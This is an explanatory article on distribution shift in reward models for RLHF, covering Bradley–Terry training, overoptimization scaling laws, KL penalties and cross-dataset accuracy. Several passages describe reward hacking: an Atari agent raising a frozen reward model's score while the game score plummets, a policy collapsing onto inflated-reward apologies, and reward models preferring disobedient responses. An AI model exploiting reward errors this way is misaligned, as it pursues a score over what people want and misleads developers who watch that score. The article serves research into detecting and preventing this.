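# Distribution shift in reward models: how to detect it and when to collect new human feedback

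## What is a reward model, and what is out of distribution for it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find the response. Language model developers use it in place of human judges because reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, needs scores for far more responses than people could read. The developers have people compare a limited number of responses, train the reward model on those comparisons, and use it to score the rest.

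*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed this division of labour as a general method, in which people teach the reward model what to achieve and reinforcement learning trains the policy to achieve it. This saves a lot of human effort, but nearly all the responses the reward model scores are ones that nobody has compared, so the scores are useful only while those responses resemble the ones people did compare.

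### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version of the pipeline, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The pipeline has three steps.

First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses yields six preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which is better), and a ranking of nine yields 36. To make the reward model, the team took an SFT model and replaced its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of next word, with one that outputs a single number. In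 the third step, the language model, now called the policy, answered prompts without human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the policy to score higher.

The number of pairs overstates how much the contractors contributed, because pairs from one ranking are closely correlated. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they had to keep all the pairs from a prompt together in one training example.

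PPO does not maximise the bare score. For a prompt x and a response y the policy receives

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, π_SFT is the probability under the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it began. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had earlier used the same recipe to train models that summarise Reddit posts, and they gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs from becoming too different from those in the reward model's training data. The second reason treats distribution shift as something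 to expect from the start.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its free offset

People supply comparisons, and the reward model has to supply numbers. The Bradley–Terry model links the two. It assumes that the probability of preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the average of −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ) over the preference pairs. Suppose the reward model scores one response 1 and another 0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, which implies that people would choose the first response 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them.

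Now suppose the scores are 5 and 4. The difference is still 1, so the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is the same. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt, such as 4 for one and −7 for another, doesn't change the prediction for any pair either. Training fixes only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by one constant so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. This sets the overall level but not the levels of individual prompts relative to each other. The same network scores all prompts, so in practice these levels are unlikely to be wild, but they were never corrected using human labels.

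This is harmless for policy training, because adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes the expected reward of all policies equally and cannot change which policy is best. But it makes comparing scores across prompts unreliable. A response that scores 5 on one prompt may be no better than one that scores 1 on another, and a low score may reflect the prompt as much as the response.

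The formula also simplifies how people judge by treating every labeller as equally consistent and ignoring the order in which the responses appear. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) applies an extended version to the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released. This version adds a multiplier for each labeller, another for how the sources of the two summaries are related, and a constant for whichever summary came first.

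### Other uses of the score

Policy training is the most demanding use of a reward model, but there are others. In best-of-N sampling, a policy generates N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Developers also use scores to filter data, keeping high-scoring responses for later fine-tuning. The free offset doesn't affect a filter that keeps the best response to each prompt, but it does affect one that applies a single threshold to all prompts.

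The score is also an inexpensive way to evaluate models and prompts. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT models by reward model score on held-out prompts. Two of the researchers also each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to put before GPT-3's prompts, and the team used reward model scores to choose between the results. Each use gives the reward model different inputs. Best-of-N sampling selects the extremes of one policy's output, while an evaluation may score text from models that did not exist when the labels were collected.

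### Language-model judges and rubrics

Learned reward models now share these jobs with other graders. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a move from scalar models with Bradley–Terry objectives towards evaluators that write a rationale before the verdict, and towards language-model judges. These judges are general models that a developer prompts to grade or compare responses. A rubric grader gives such a judge a list of criteria for the prompt at hand. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form, in which the judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria marked true divided by the total of all positive weights. If two merits have weights of 3 and 1 and a fault has a weight of −1, a response with only the first merit and the fault earns (3 − 1) / 4, or 0.5.

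Rubrics are appealing because a developer can see which criterion lowered a response's score, which a single learned number does not reveal. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the stronger claim that rubric rewards work well on responses from other policies because they ignore irrelevant features by design. The design may not guarantee this, since a model still has to apply the rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, point out that the method depends on the reliability of both the rubric's generator and its evaluator. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges and found that the choice of judge alone substantially changed the quality of the trained policy.

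Developers have mostly combined the graders. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes a mixture of fixed rules, scalar reward models and generative reward models, which are language models that produce an evaluation. It rates the scalar models as efficient and low in variance but easier for a policy to exploit, and the generative ones as more robust but noisier. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic and code. For tasks without a checkable answer, it uses a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference. The developers trained that model on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above, so inputs can still fall outside the newer grader's training distribution of human comparisons.

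### Four ways to leave the training distribution

A preference pair is made in three stages: a user from some population writes a prompt, some set of models or writers produces two responses, and a person judges them. "In distribution" means all three stages work as they did when the developers collected the data.

InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from people trying out early models on OpenAI's website. Over 96% of the text was in English, and 45.6% of the prompts were requests to generate text. Most of the responses came from SFT models. The summarisation data come from a wider range of sources. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* counts 81 sources of summaries in the release, including people as well as pretrained models, SFT models and PPO policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Even so, Stiennon and colleagues described their comparisons as coming from a relatively narrow distribution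 of summaries.

Prompts can change while the responses stay the same. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, isolated this kind of shift by translating Reddit posts into French, Spanish and German while leaving the summaries in English. In ordinary use, new customers, topics and tasks bring new prompts.

Responses can change while the prompts stay familiar. In the summarisation project, the Reddit posts were of the same kind throughout, but the policies learned to write longer summaries during reinforcement learning. Policy training inherently causes this kind of change. Leike and colleagues pointed out early on that a reward model has to be accurate on behaviour the policy has not yet tried, so that it can guide the policy towards good responses and away from bad ones. They considered the shift more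 serious for the reward model than for the policy, because fine-tuning can sometimes correct a policy if the reward model is still accurate.

Both can change at once, and the reward model's scores can still be good. Stiennon and colleagues took the reward model they had trained on Reddit posts and applied it to summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, where the source texts and the summaries were both new. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%).

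The remaining change, called concept shift, is in how people judge the same prompt and responses. The InstructGPT labellers prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but for the final evaluation the team told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. Labellers could therefore prefer a helpful answer to a dangerous request under the first instruction and reject the same answer under the second. The other three changes are forms of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but a person would still judge any given pair as before.

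A change of labellers can have a milder version of the same effect. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose judgements were in the training data. The drop is small, but the test was gentle because the same team had recruited and instructed all the labellers. Software can look for covariate shift in the text of prompts and responses, but only new human judgements can reveal concept shift because it doesn't change that text.

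### Near and far

How far an input is from the training data matters, as well as how it differs. Near-OOD inputs differ modestly from the training data and still look like plausible prompts and responses, while far-OOD inputs don't resemble anything in it. LeVine and colleagues simulated this range by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words, using a higher probability of change to represent a greater distance. At low probabilities a summary has a few odd words in it, and at high probabilities it is nonsense. They acknowledged that these changes don't represent any real shift, and that the original human label may no longer apply to badly scrambled text.

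An input that looks far from the training data to a person may be near it for the reward model. French summaries share few words with English ones, yet the reward model behaved on translated text much as it did at a perturbation rate of only about 15%. LeVine and colleagues suspected that the model's earlier training on many languages had already given translations similar internal representations. Near-OOD inputs deserve more suspicion than far-OOD ones because the reward model tends to stay confident on them while its accuracy falls.

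### Three measures

Accuracy on pairs is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Guessing gets 50%, and no model can reach 100% where people disagree. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Accuracy on pairs is the standard measure, and *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports it on five public benchmarks, but it is an imperfect guide to how useful a reward model will be in training. When Zhang and colleagues had one judge give ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts, its accuracy fell in all four settings they tested. The ratings still produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, though several of those margins were within the variation between runs. The ratings separated responses that the true-or-false verdicts had left tied.

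A reward model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Its confidence on a pair of responses is the Bradley–Terry probability that the response it scores higher is the preferred one. A calibrated model should get about 80 of 100 pairs right when its confidence on each is 0.8. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of pairs with similar confidence, with each bin weighted by the number of pairs in it.

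AUROC measures how well a detector recognizes unfamiliar inputs, not how well the reward model scores them. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUROC can still flag inputs that the reward model scores correctly, as it might have done with the news summaries.

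## Why does training against a reward model cause the shift?

The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, which usually generated the responses people compared, so at the start of reinforcement learning its responses look just like those. The algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely and the rest less likely. The slightly changed policy generates the next batch, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm updates the policy again. After many rounds, the policy may mostly write responses that the SFT model would almost never have written. The reward model still scores these responses, but only by extrapolating from the comparisons it was trained on.

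Policy training favours responses that score highly, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. The algorithm can't distinguish the two, so training also moves the policy towards responses where the reward model is wrong. Drift from new customers or new topics is different because it is unrelated to the reward model's errors.

A formula describes where the process would end if it ran to completion. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is

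π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the optimal policy as an exponential tilting of the starting policy, so errors in the reward model change response probabilities exponentially. If the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.05 and the reward model overrates one response by 0.5, the tilted policy gives that response exp(10), or about 22,000, times the relative probability it would have had with a correct score. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but they move towards it.

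### A toy case

Suppose responses differ in one property x, say the amount of detail, and the true reward is 2x − x². More detail helps up to x = 1, where the reward is 1, and hurts after that. The reward model is a least-squares line fitted to people's ratings of responses spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 0.5, which is about 0.04 + 1.5x.

On the training range this is an excellent reward model. It is never wrong by more than about 0.04. The truth and the line both rise all the way from 0 to 0.5, so the line also ranks every pair correctly, and its accuracy on held-out pairs from that range is 100%. Further out it does much worse:

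| x | True reward | Score from the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.04 |

A policy trained to increase the line's score improves until x = 1 and then gets worse, but its score rises at a constant rate throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the run was successful. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the line ranks every pair in the wrong order, so its accuracy there is 0%. At x = 2 the error is about 3.0, more than 70 times the largest error in the training range.

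### Why more labels of the same kind may not help

Rating a million more responses between 0 and 0.5 would barely move the line, because it is already the best line for that range. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the same argument for reward models in general.

Let L_π(θ) be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with parameters θ on preference pairs from policy π. With unlimited comparisons of SFT responses, training finds θ°, the parameters with the lowest loss on the SFT model's pairs. But the current policy needs θ\*, the parameters with the lowest loss on its own pairs. By the definition of a minimum,

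L_π(θ°) ≥ L_π(θ\*)

and the two sides typically match only at the first update, while the policy is still the SFT model. Statisticians call an estimate inconsistent if unlimited data don't bring it to the right value, and θ° is an inconsistent estimate of θ\*. The policy updates depend on the scores, so they generally become inconsistent too. The whole procedure may then miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and unlimited training. In the toy case, the best line for a policy whose responses lie between 1.5 and 2 is about 3.04 − 1.5x, which slopes the opposite way. No number of ratings between 0 and 0.5 will produce it.

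Ackermann and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) among earlier work that connected overoptimization with distribution shift. Its subtitle is "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". Regret is the best true reward a policy could have earned minus what it did earn. The toy case is an example, since the training error never exceeds about 0.04 but the regret at x = 2 is 1, all the reward there was to gain.

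The inconsistency argument holds only if no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. If some setting did, it would have the lowest possible loss on every policy's pairs. Unlimited labels on the SFT model's responses would then be enough, as long as the SFT model gives every possible response some probability, which a language model's output layer ensures. Leike and colleagues noted that even a lookup table could learn the correct reward with enough capacity and infinite data from the right distribution. They then asked whether an affordable number of labels could get close.

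If the reward model in the toy case includes an x² term, three error-free ratings recover the true reward everywhere. But if we collect 100 ratings between 0 and 0.5, each with a random error of standard deviation 0.1, the fitted curve's typical error is about 0.015 in the middle of that range and about 1.6 at x = 2. More ratings from the same range now reduce the error at x = 2, but matching the precision in the middle of the range would take about 12,000 times as many. Adding a few ratings near x = 2 would reduce the error there much faster.

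The inequality also doesn't determine how large the loss is. Ackermann and colleagues illustrated the loss with a reward model that had a single hidden layer of four units, too small to represent the wavy two-dimensional reward they used. Its accuracy on the policy's current samples fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then declined. A network with billions of parameters can represent much more, so the gap between θ° and θ\* may be small. For large reward models, the bigger problem is probably the shortage of labels in the region where the policy ends up. Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting the old labels towards the current policy's responses, which addresses the inconsistency but adds no human judgements in that region.

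### Agents trained against a frozen reward model

Atari games have a built-in score, which gave researchers an early chance to observe the whole process. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. The agents learned from demonstrations and from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program made the comparisons, favouring the clip with more true game reward. The reward model and the agent were trained together, and the annotator kept comparing new clips from the current agent, providing up to 6,800 labels in total.

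Leike and colleagues reproduce what happened when the team stopped the feedback. The team froze the fully trained reward model from the best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The frozen model's reward rose during training, while the actual game score plummeted.

The reward model failed even though its labels covered clips from successive stages of an earlier agent's training, which is broader coverage than a set of SFT responses gives. The new agent presumably reached situations the earlier one had never visited. Leike and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing feedback, because without it nobody could correct the loopholes the agent found.

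*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a similar case with a language model. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy kept producing apologies because they received inflated rewards, and the training run collapsed.

### How true reward rises and falls

A single failed run doesn't show how much optimisation a reward model can take. Measuring that with people would require a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" reward model, treating its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with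 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

They expressed the distance from the initial policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 responses corresponds to about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and choosing from 60,000 to about 10. The average gold score, counted from the initial policy's level, followed two curves:

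Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises and β how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the parabola after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. They acknowledged that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

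Larger proxies had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the downturn. Policy size had surprisingly little effect on where the downturn began, as gold scores peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

More training data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons didn't help much. The validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

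Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth proportional to M. Growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the safer conclusion is that returns diminish very quickly.

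Their theory puts an upper limit on the average gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the spread of true reward among responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If the data term is smaller, letting the policy move further can't raise the limit, but collecting more comparisons can raise it slowly. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm and raises the limit by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

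All of this evidence uses models in place of people. Gao and colleagues warned that the gold and proxy models may be correlated in ways that people and reward models are not, and that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these results, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the general shape has firmer support than the exact formula.

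### How much is shift, and how much is selection?

Some of the disappointment would occur even if the reward model were equally accurate everywhere. Suppose its errors are random noise of the same size on every response, familiar or unfamiliar. The highest-scoring response out of many will tend to have a lucky error, so its true quality will be lower than its score suggests. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. If true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, then on average

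true reward above the mean = score above the mean × Var(true) / ( Var(true) + Var(error) )

If true reward and the reward model's error have equal variances, a response that scores 2 points above the mean is on average 1 point better than the mean. The policy gains less true reward than the score indicates, but true reward never falls as the score rises.

The gold score did fall in the experiments, so this kind of selection can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues expected the fall to come mostly from responses outside the training distribution. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model would keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. On their reading, selection makes the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score from the start, and distribution shift causes most of the later decline.

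That division is an interpretation of the fitted constants, and the team never measured the two parts separately. A reader of the LessWrong post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* doubted that such effects separate so neatly. Someone agreed in reply that only some of the regressional part separates cleanly and that the rest is "a bit blurry".

Best-of-n sampling shows why. The policy doesn't change at all, yet the gold score still peaks and falls. One of the prompts in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. Among 100 responses, its favourite was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The same policy wrote both. One could call the tornado answer in-distribution because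 the policy that supplied the training responses can produce it, or out-of-distribution because such answers are too rare for the comparisons to have covered them. (Single prompts are also erratic: the winner among 30,000 responses had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge.)

The results of Aouad and colleagues strengthen the case for selection. Their training pairs and test candidates all came from one fixed policy, though the test prompts were new. Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent random draws, which leaves no features to extrapolate from, yet its predicted dependence on data still fits well. Too little information about the best responses can apparently limit the gain even when the kind of response doesn't change.

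But this theory explains why true reward stops rising better than it explains why it falls. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. For any policy that chooses using only those comparisons, the average score therefore equals the average true reward. More optimisation can stop helping once the useful information in the comparisons is exhausted, but it can't make things worse on average. True reward falls only if the reward model systematically overrates some of the responses it favours. This is easiest to imagine for responses far from the labelled ones, as in the toy case, although the reward model may well have overrated apologies in ordinary responses too.

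Some of the disagreement is about terminology. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book's course calls the issue a measurement problem, not a generalization problem. But it also attributes the false gains to regions of the reward model that don't correspond to real usage, which is close to what others mean by distribution shift. A more direct test would compare the reward model's errors on high-scoring responses from the SFT model with its errors on equally high-scoring responses from the trained policy. Selection affects both groups, so larger errors on the trained policy's responses would be evidence of shift. Until someone runs this test with human labels, it seems reasonable to attribute much of the decline to shift and a good part of the gap that opens earlier to selection.

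A policy doesn't always find errors in the reward model to exploit as training changes its outputs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language-model judge with calibrated probabilities to reward a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on tasks that have an answer key. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 samples, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The run was short, though, and correctness is a more stable target than human preference.

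### What the KL penalty limits

The KL penalty is the standard protection against this shift. It works only by keeping the policy close to the SFT model, and doesn't correct the reward model's scores.

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of most of their runs. When they added it, the policy reached the same gold score at any given KL distance from its starting point as it did without the penalty, but it stopped moving sooner. They compared the effect to early stopping and cautioned that the result might depend heavily on training settings. They also found that KL distance is a crude measure of optimisation. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did for a similar improvement, and a policy can change a lot in ways that don't affect its reward, or very little in a way that affects it greatly. A KL limit that is safe for one method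 therefore may not be safe for another.

In theory, the penalty can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. With such errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the initial policy, and its KL divergence from that policy can be so small that a limit on drift doesn't catch it. Suppose the initial policy writes a certain response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. A policy that writes it once in a thousand times gains about 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats. By comparison, merely choosing the better of two responses gives a divergence of about 0.19 nats.

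Kwa and colleagues proved that if reward errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper bound, then loosening the KL penalty lets true quality grow without limit. Scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, mostly appeared light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. Producing the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so such sequences would not cause catastrophic failure with that model. The independence assumption is harder to accept. Kwa and colleagues thought that real reward errors probably violate it, and the errors of a reward model that overrates length or apologies clearly do.

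A tight penalty also keeps the policy away from better responses that the reward model could still score correctly. In one summarisation experiment, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reward model but, partway through training, began measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the SFT model. The policy's win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a gold reward model, rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. In this single run with a 1-billion-parameter model, the reward model remained useful further from the SFT model than the original penalty let the policy go.

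## How much worse do reward models get on unfamiliar inputs?

Published results range from no drop in accuracy to accuracy below chance. The drop depends on what has changed, and the reported figure also depends on how researchers measured it. A reward model can score lower on a new test set because the inputs are unfamiliar, or because the two responses in each pair are closer in quality and the better one is harder to identify. Harder pairs would also lower the score of a reward model trained on that kind of input, so a lower score alone isn't evidence of distribution shift.

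### Translating the prompts or the responses

LeVine and colleagues kept the difficulty nearly constant by using the same pairs throughout. They tested one OpenAssistant reward model, built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with well under a billion parameters. The reward model's training data included the Reddit summary comparisons. They machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both, and used the original human labels as the correct answers. The results below are averages over French, Spanish and German.

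| Translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Posts (prompts) | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Summaries (responses) | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the posts lowered accuracy by 2 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by nearly 7. Since guessing gets 50%, translating the summaries removed about 30% of the model's advantage over guessing. Accuracy was similar across languages, from 65.2% with German summaries to 66.4% with Spanish ones. It was slightly lower still when both the post and the summary were in French, so the mismatch between an English post and a French summary doesn't explain the loss. This reward model was much more sensitive to changes in the responses, which policy training alters, than to changes in the prompts.

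If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, adding its calibration error to its accuracy gives a rough estimate of its average confidence. With translated summaries, accuracy fell by almost 7 points, but estimated confidence fell by only about 1, from about 87% on the English pairs to 86%. With translated posts, estimated confidence fell to 81%, a larger drop than in accuracy, which would explain why calibration improved.

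LeVine and colleagues varied the size of the shift in their word-scrambling test. At a 25% scrambling rate, one sentence ended "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". Light damage to the summaries reduced accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. Under heavy damage, confidence dropped as well, and calibration became better than on untouched text. This good calibration has little practical value, because a model that is right half the time and 50% confident is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between responses.

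Even completely random posts reduced accuracy less than the team expected. The model could apparently score many summaries correctly without a usable source text, presumably from how well they were written. This suggests that its scores depended little on the post.

These results come from one small, old model and one kind of text. Some of the loss may come from translation errors, since a badly translated summary, like a scrambled one, may no longer fit its original label. A trained policy usually writes fluent text in the expected language, so its responses differ from the training data in style and content. LeVine and colleagues left shifts in style and subject matter for future work.

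### Separating shift from difficulty

Another way to control for difficulty is to keep the test set fixed and change the training data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, mainly studied reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels. For reference, they also trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the original labels of several preference datasets and tested each one on the others. These are the accuracies of their Qwen3-8B models on three datasets about helpfulness:

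| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.2% | 58.4% | 71.9% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 65.4% | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 69.7% | 63.0% | 77.4% |

Because test sets differ in difficulty, the loss on unfamiliar inputs is clearer from comparing models on the same test set, down a column of the table, than from comparing one model's scores along a row. On UltraFeedback, the model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored 75.2%, which is 2.2 points below the 77.4% scored by the model trained on UltraFeedback. The Anthropic Helpful model's row hides this loss because the model scored only 71.3% on its own test set. The largest loss in the table is 13.9 points, for the model trained on Anthropic Helpful and tested on HelpSteer3.

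This loss averaged 5.2 points across two model families and all the dataset pairs. The average for the helpfulness datasets alone was about 8.4 points, which implies only about 2 for the harmlessness datasets. Losses can therefore differ widely from the overall average, even for models of the same size trained with the same method.

The comparison controls for difficulty but doesn't show which difference between the datasets caused the loss. Preferred responses average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. Human annotators labelled both, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4, so some of the loss may be concept shift. The datasets also differ more than sixfold in size. Because of these differences, Le and colleagues call the result a compound shift.

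In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) report results that allow the same comparison for a smaller model, Gemma-2B. They trained it on UltraFeedback, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH), or on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. Training on a dataset other than the target one lowered the score by about 10 points on average. The largest drop was 16 points, for the model trained on Arena votes and tested on HH. The model trained on UltraFeedback showed no drop on Arena pairs, scoring 74.4% compared with 74.1% for the model trained on Arena votes. Data from a different source can evidently work just as well if it covers what the reward model needs to judge.

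### Large shifts that work and smaller ones that fail

People can't reliably predict how much accuracy a reward model will lose from how different two tasks look to them. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 69 shifts in eight categories. They fine-tuned LLaMA reward models on one dataset and tested them on another, usually with pairs of responses in which one was clearly better. Some shifts were large changes, such as from cooking to mathematics, from English to Spanish, or from easy puzzles to hard ones. Others tested for a particular mistake, such as preferring flattery, repeating common misconceptions or relying on response length.

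They also wanted to distinguish failures of generalization from limits of the underlying model, which might do badly on Spanish because it had seen little Spanish text. Their measure, called elicitation, is

elicitation = S / T

where S is the accuracy on the target task after training on the source task, and T is the best accuracy they could reach by training on up to 650 examples from the target task or a cleaned version of it. If S is 60% and T is 90%, the reward model shows two-thirds of the accuracy it is known to be capable of. If T is also 60%, the task is simply hard for that model. T isn't a perfect ceiling, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledged, because the target examples can teach new skills or contain shortcuts.

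Many of the large shifts reduced performance only slightly. The 30-billion-parameter model, trained only on Python programming problems, scored 84% on US history questions, with an elicitation of 87%. Trained on ordinary Python, it reached 96% elicitation on problems in an altered version of the language. But some shifts that looked smaller caused basic failures. After training on ordinary instructions, the model rated plainly disobedient responses above obedient ones when the prompt offered the responder $100 to disobey. It also rated accurate answers above wrong ones when the instruction was to give wrong ones. The model's accuracy averaged 66% across all 69 shifts.

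Clymer and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to recognise something that usually accompanies following instructions. They compared it with a baseline that always picks the response with lower perplexity, the one the original language model finds more predictable. The reward model agreed with this baseline on 70% of the test pairs, more often than it picked the correct response. Correct responses are often the more predictable ones, so a preference for predictable text would look like good generalization until someone tested it on pairs where the correct response was less predictable. But the team couldn't confirm that the model had learned this shortcut during fine-tuning, because the overlap between its mistakes and the baseline's depended only weakly on how well the shortcut worked in training.

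Larger models generalized better across the large shifts but not, on average, across the shifts designed to expose particular mistakes. On the 15 hardest and most varied shifts, standard fine-tuning improved elicitation by only 4 percentage points over the perplexity baseline. Matching T would have improved it by 48 percentage points.

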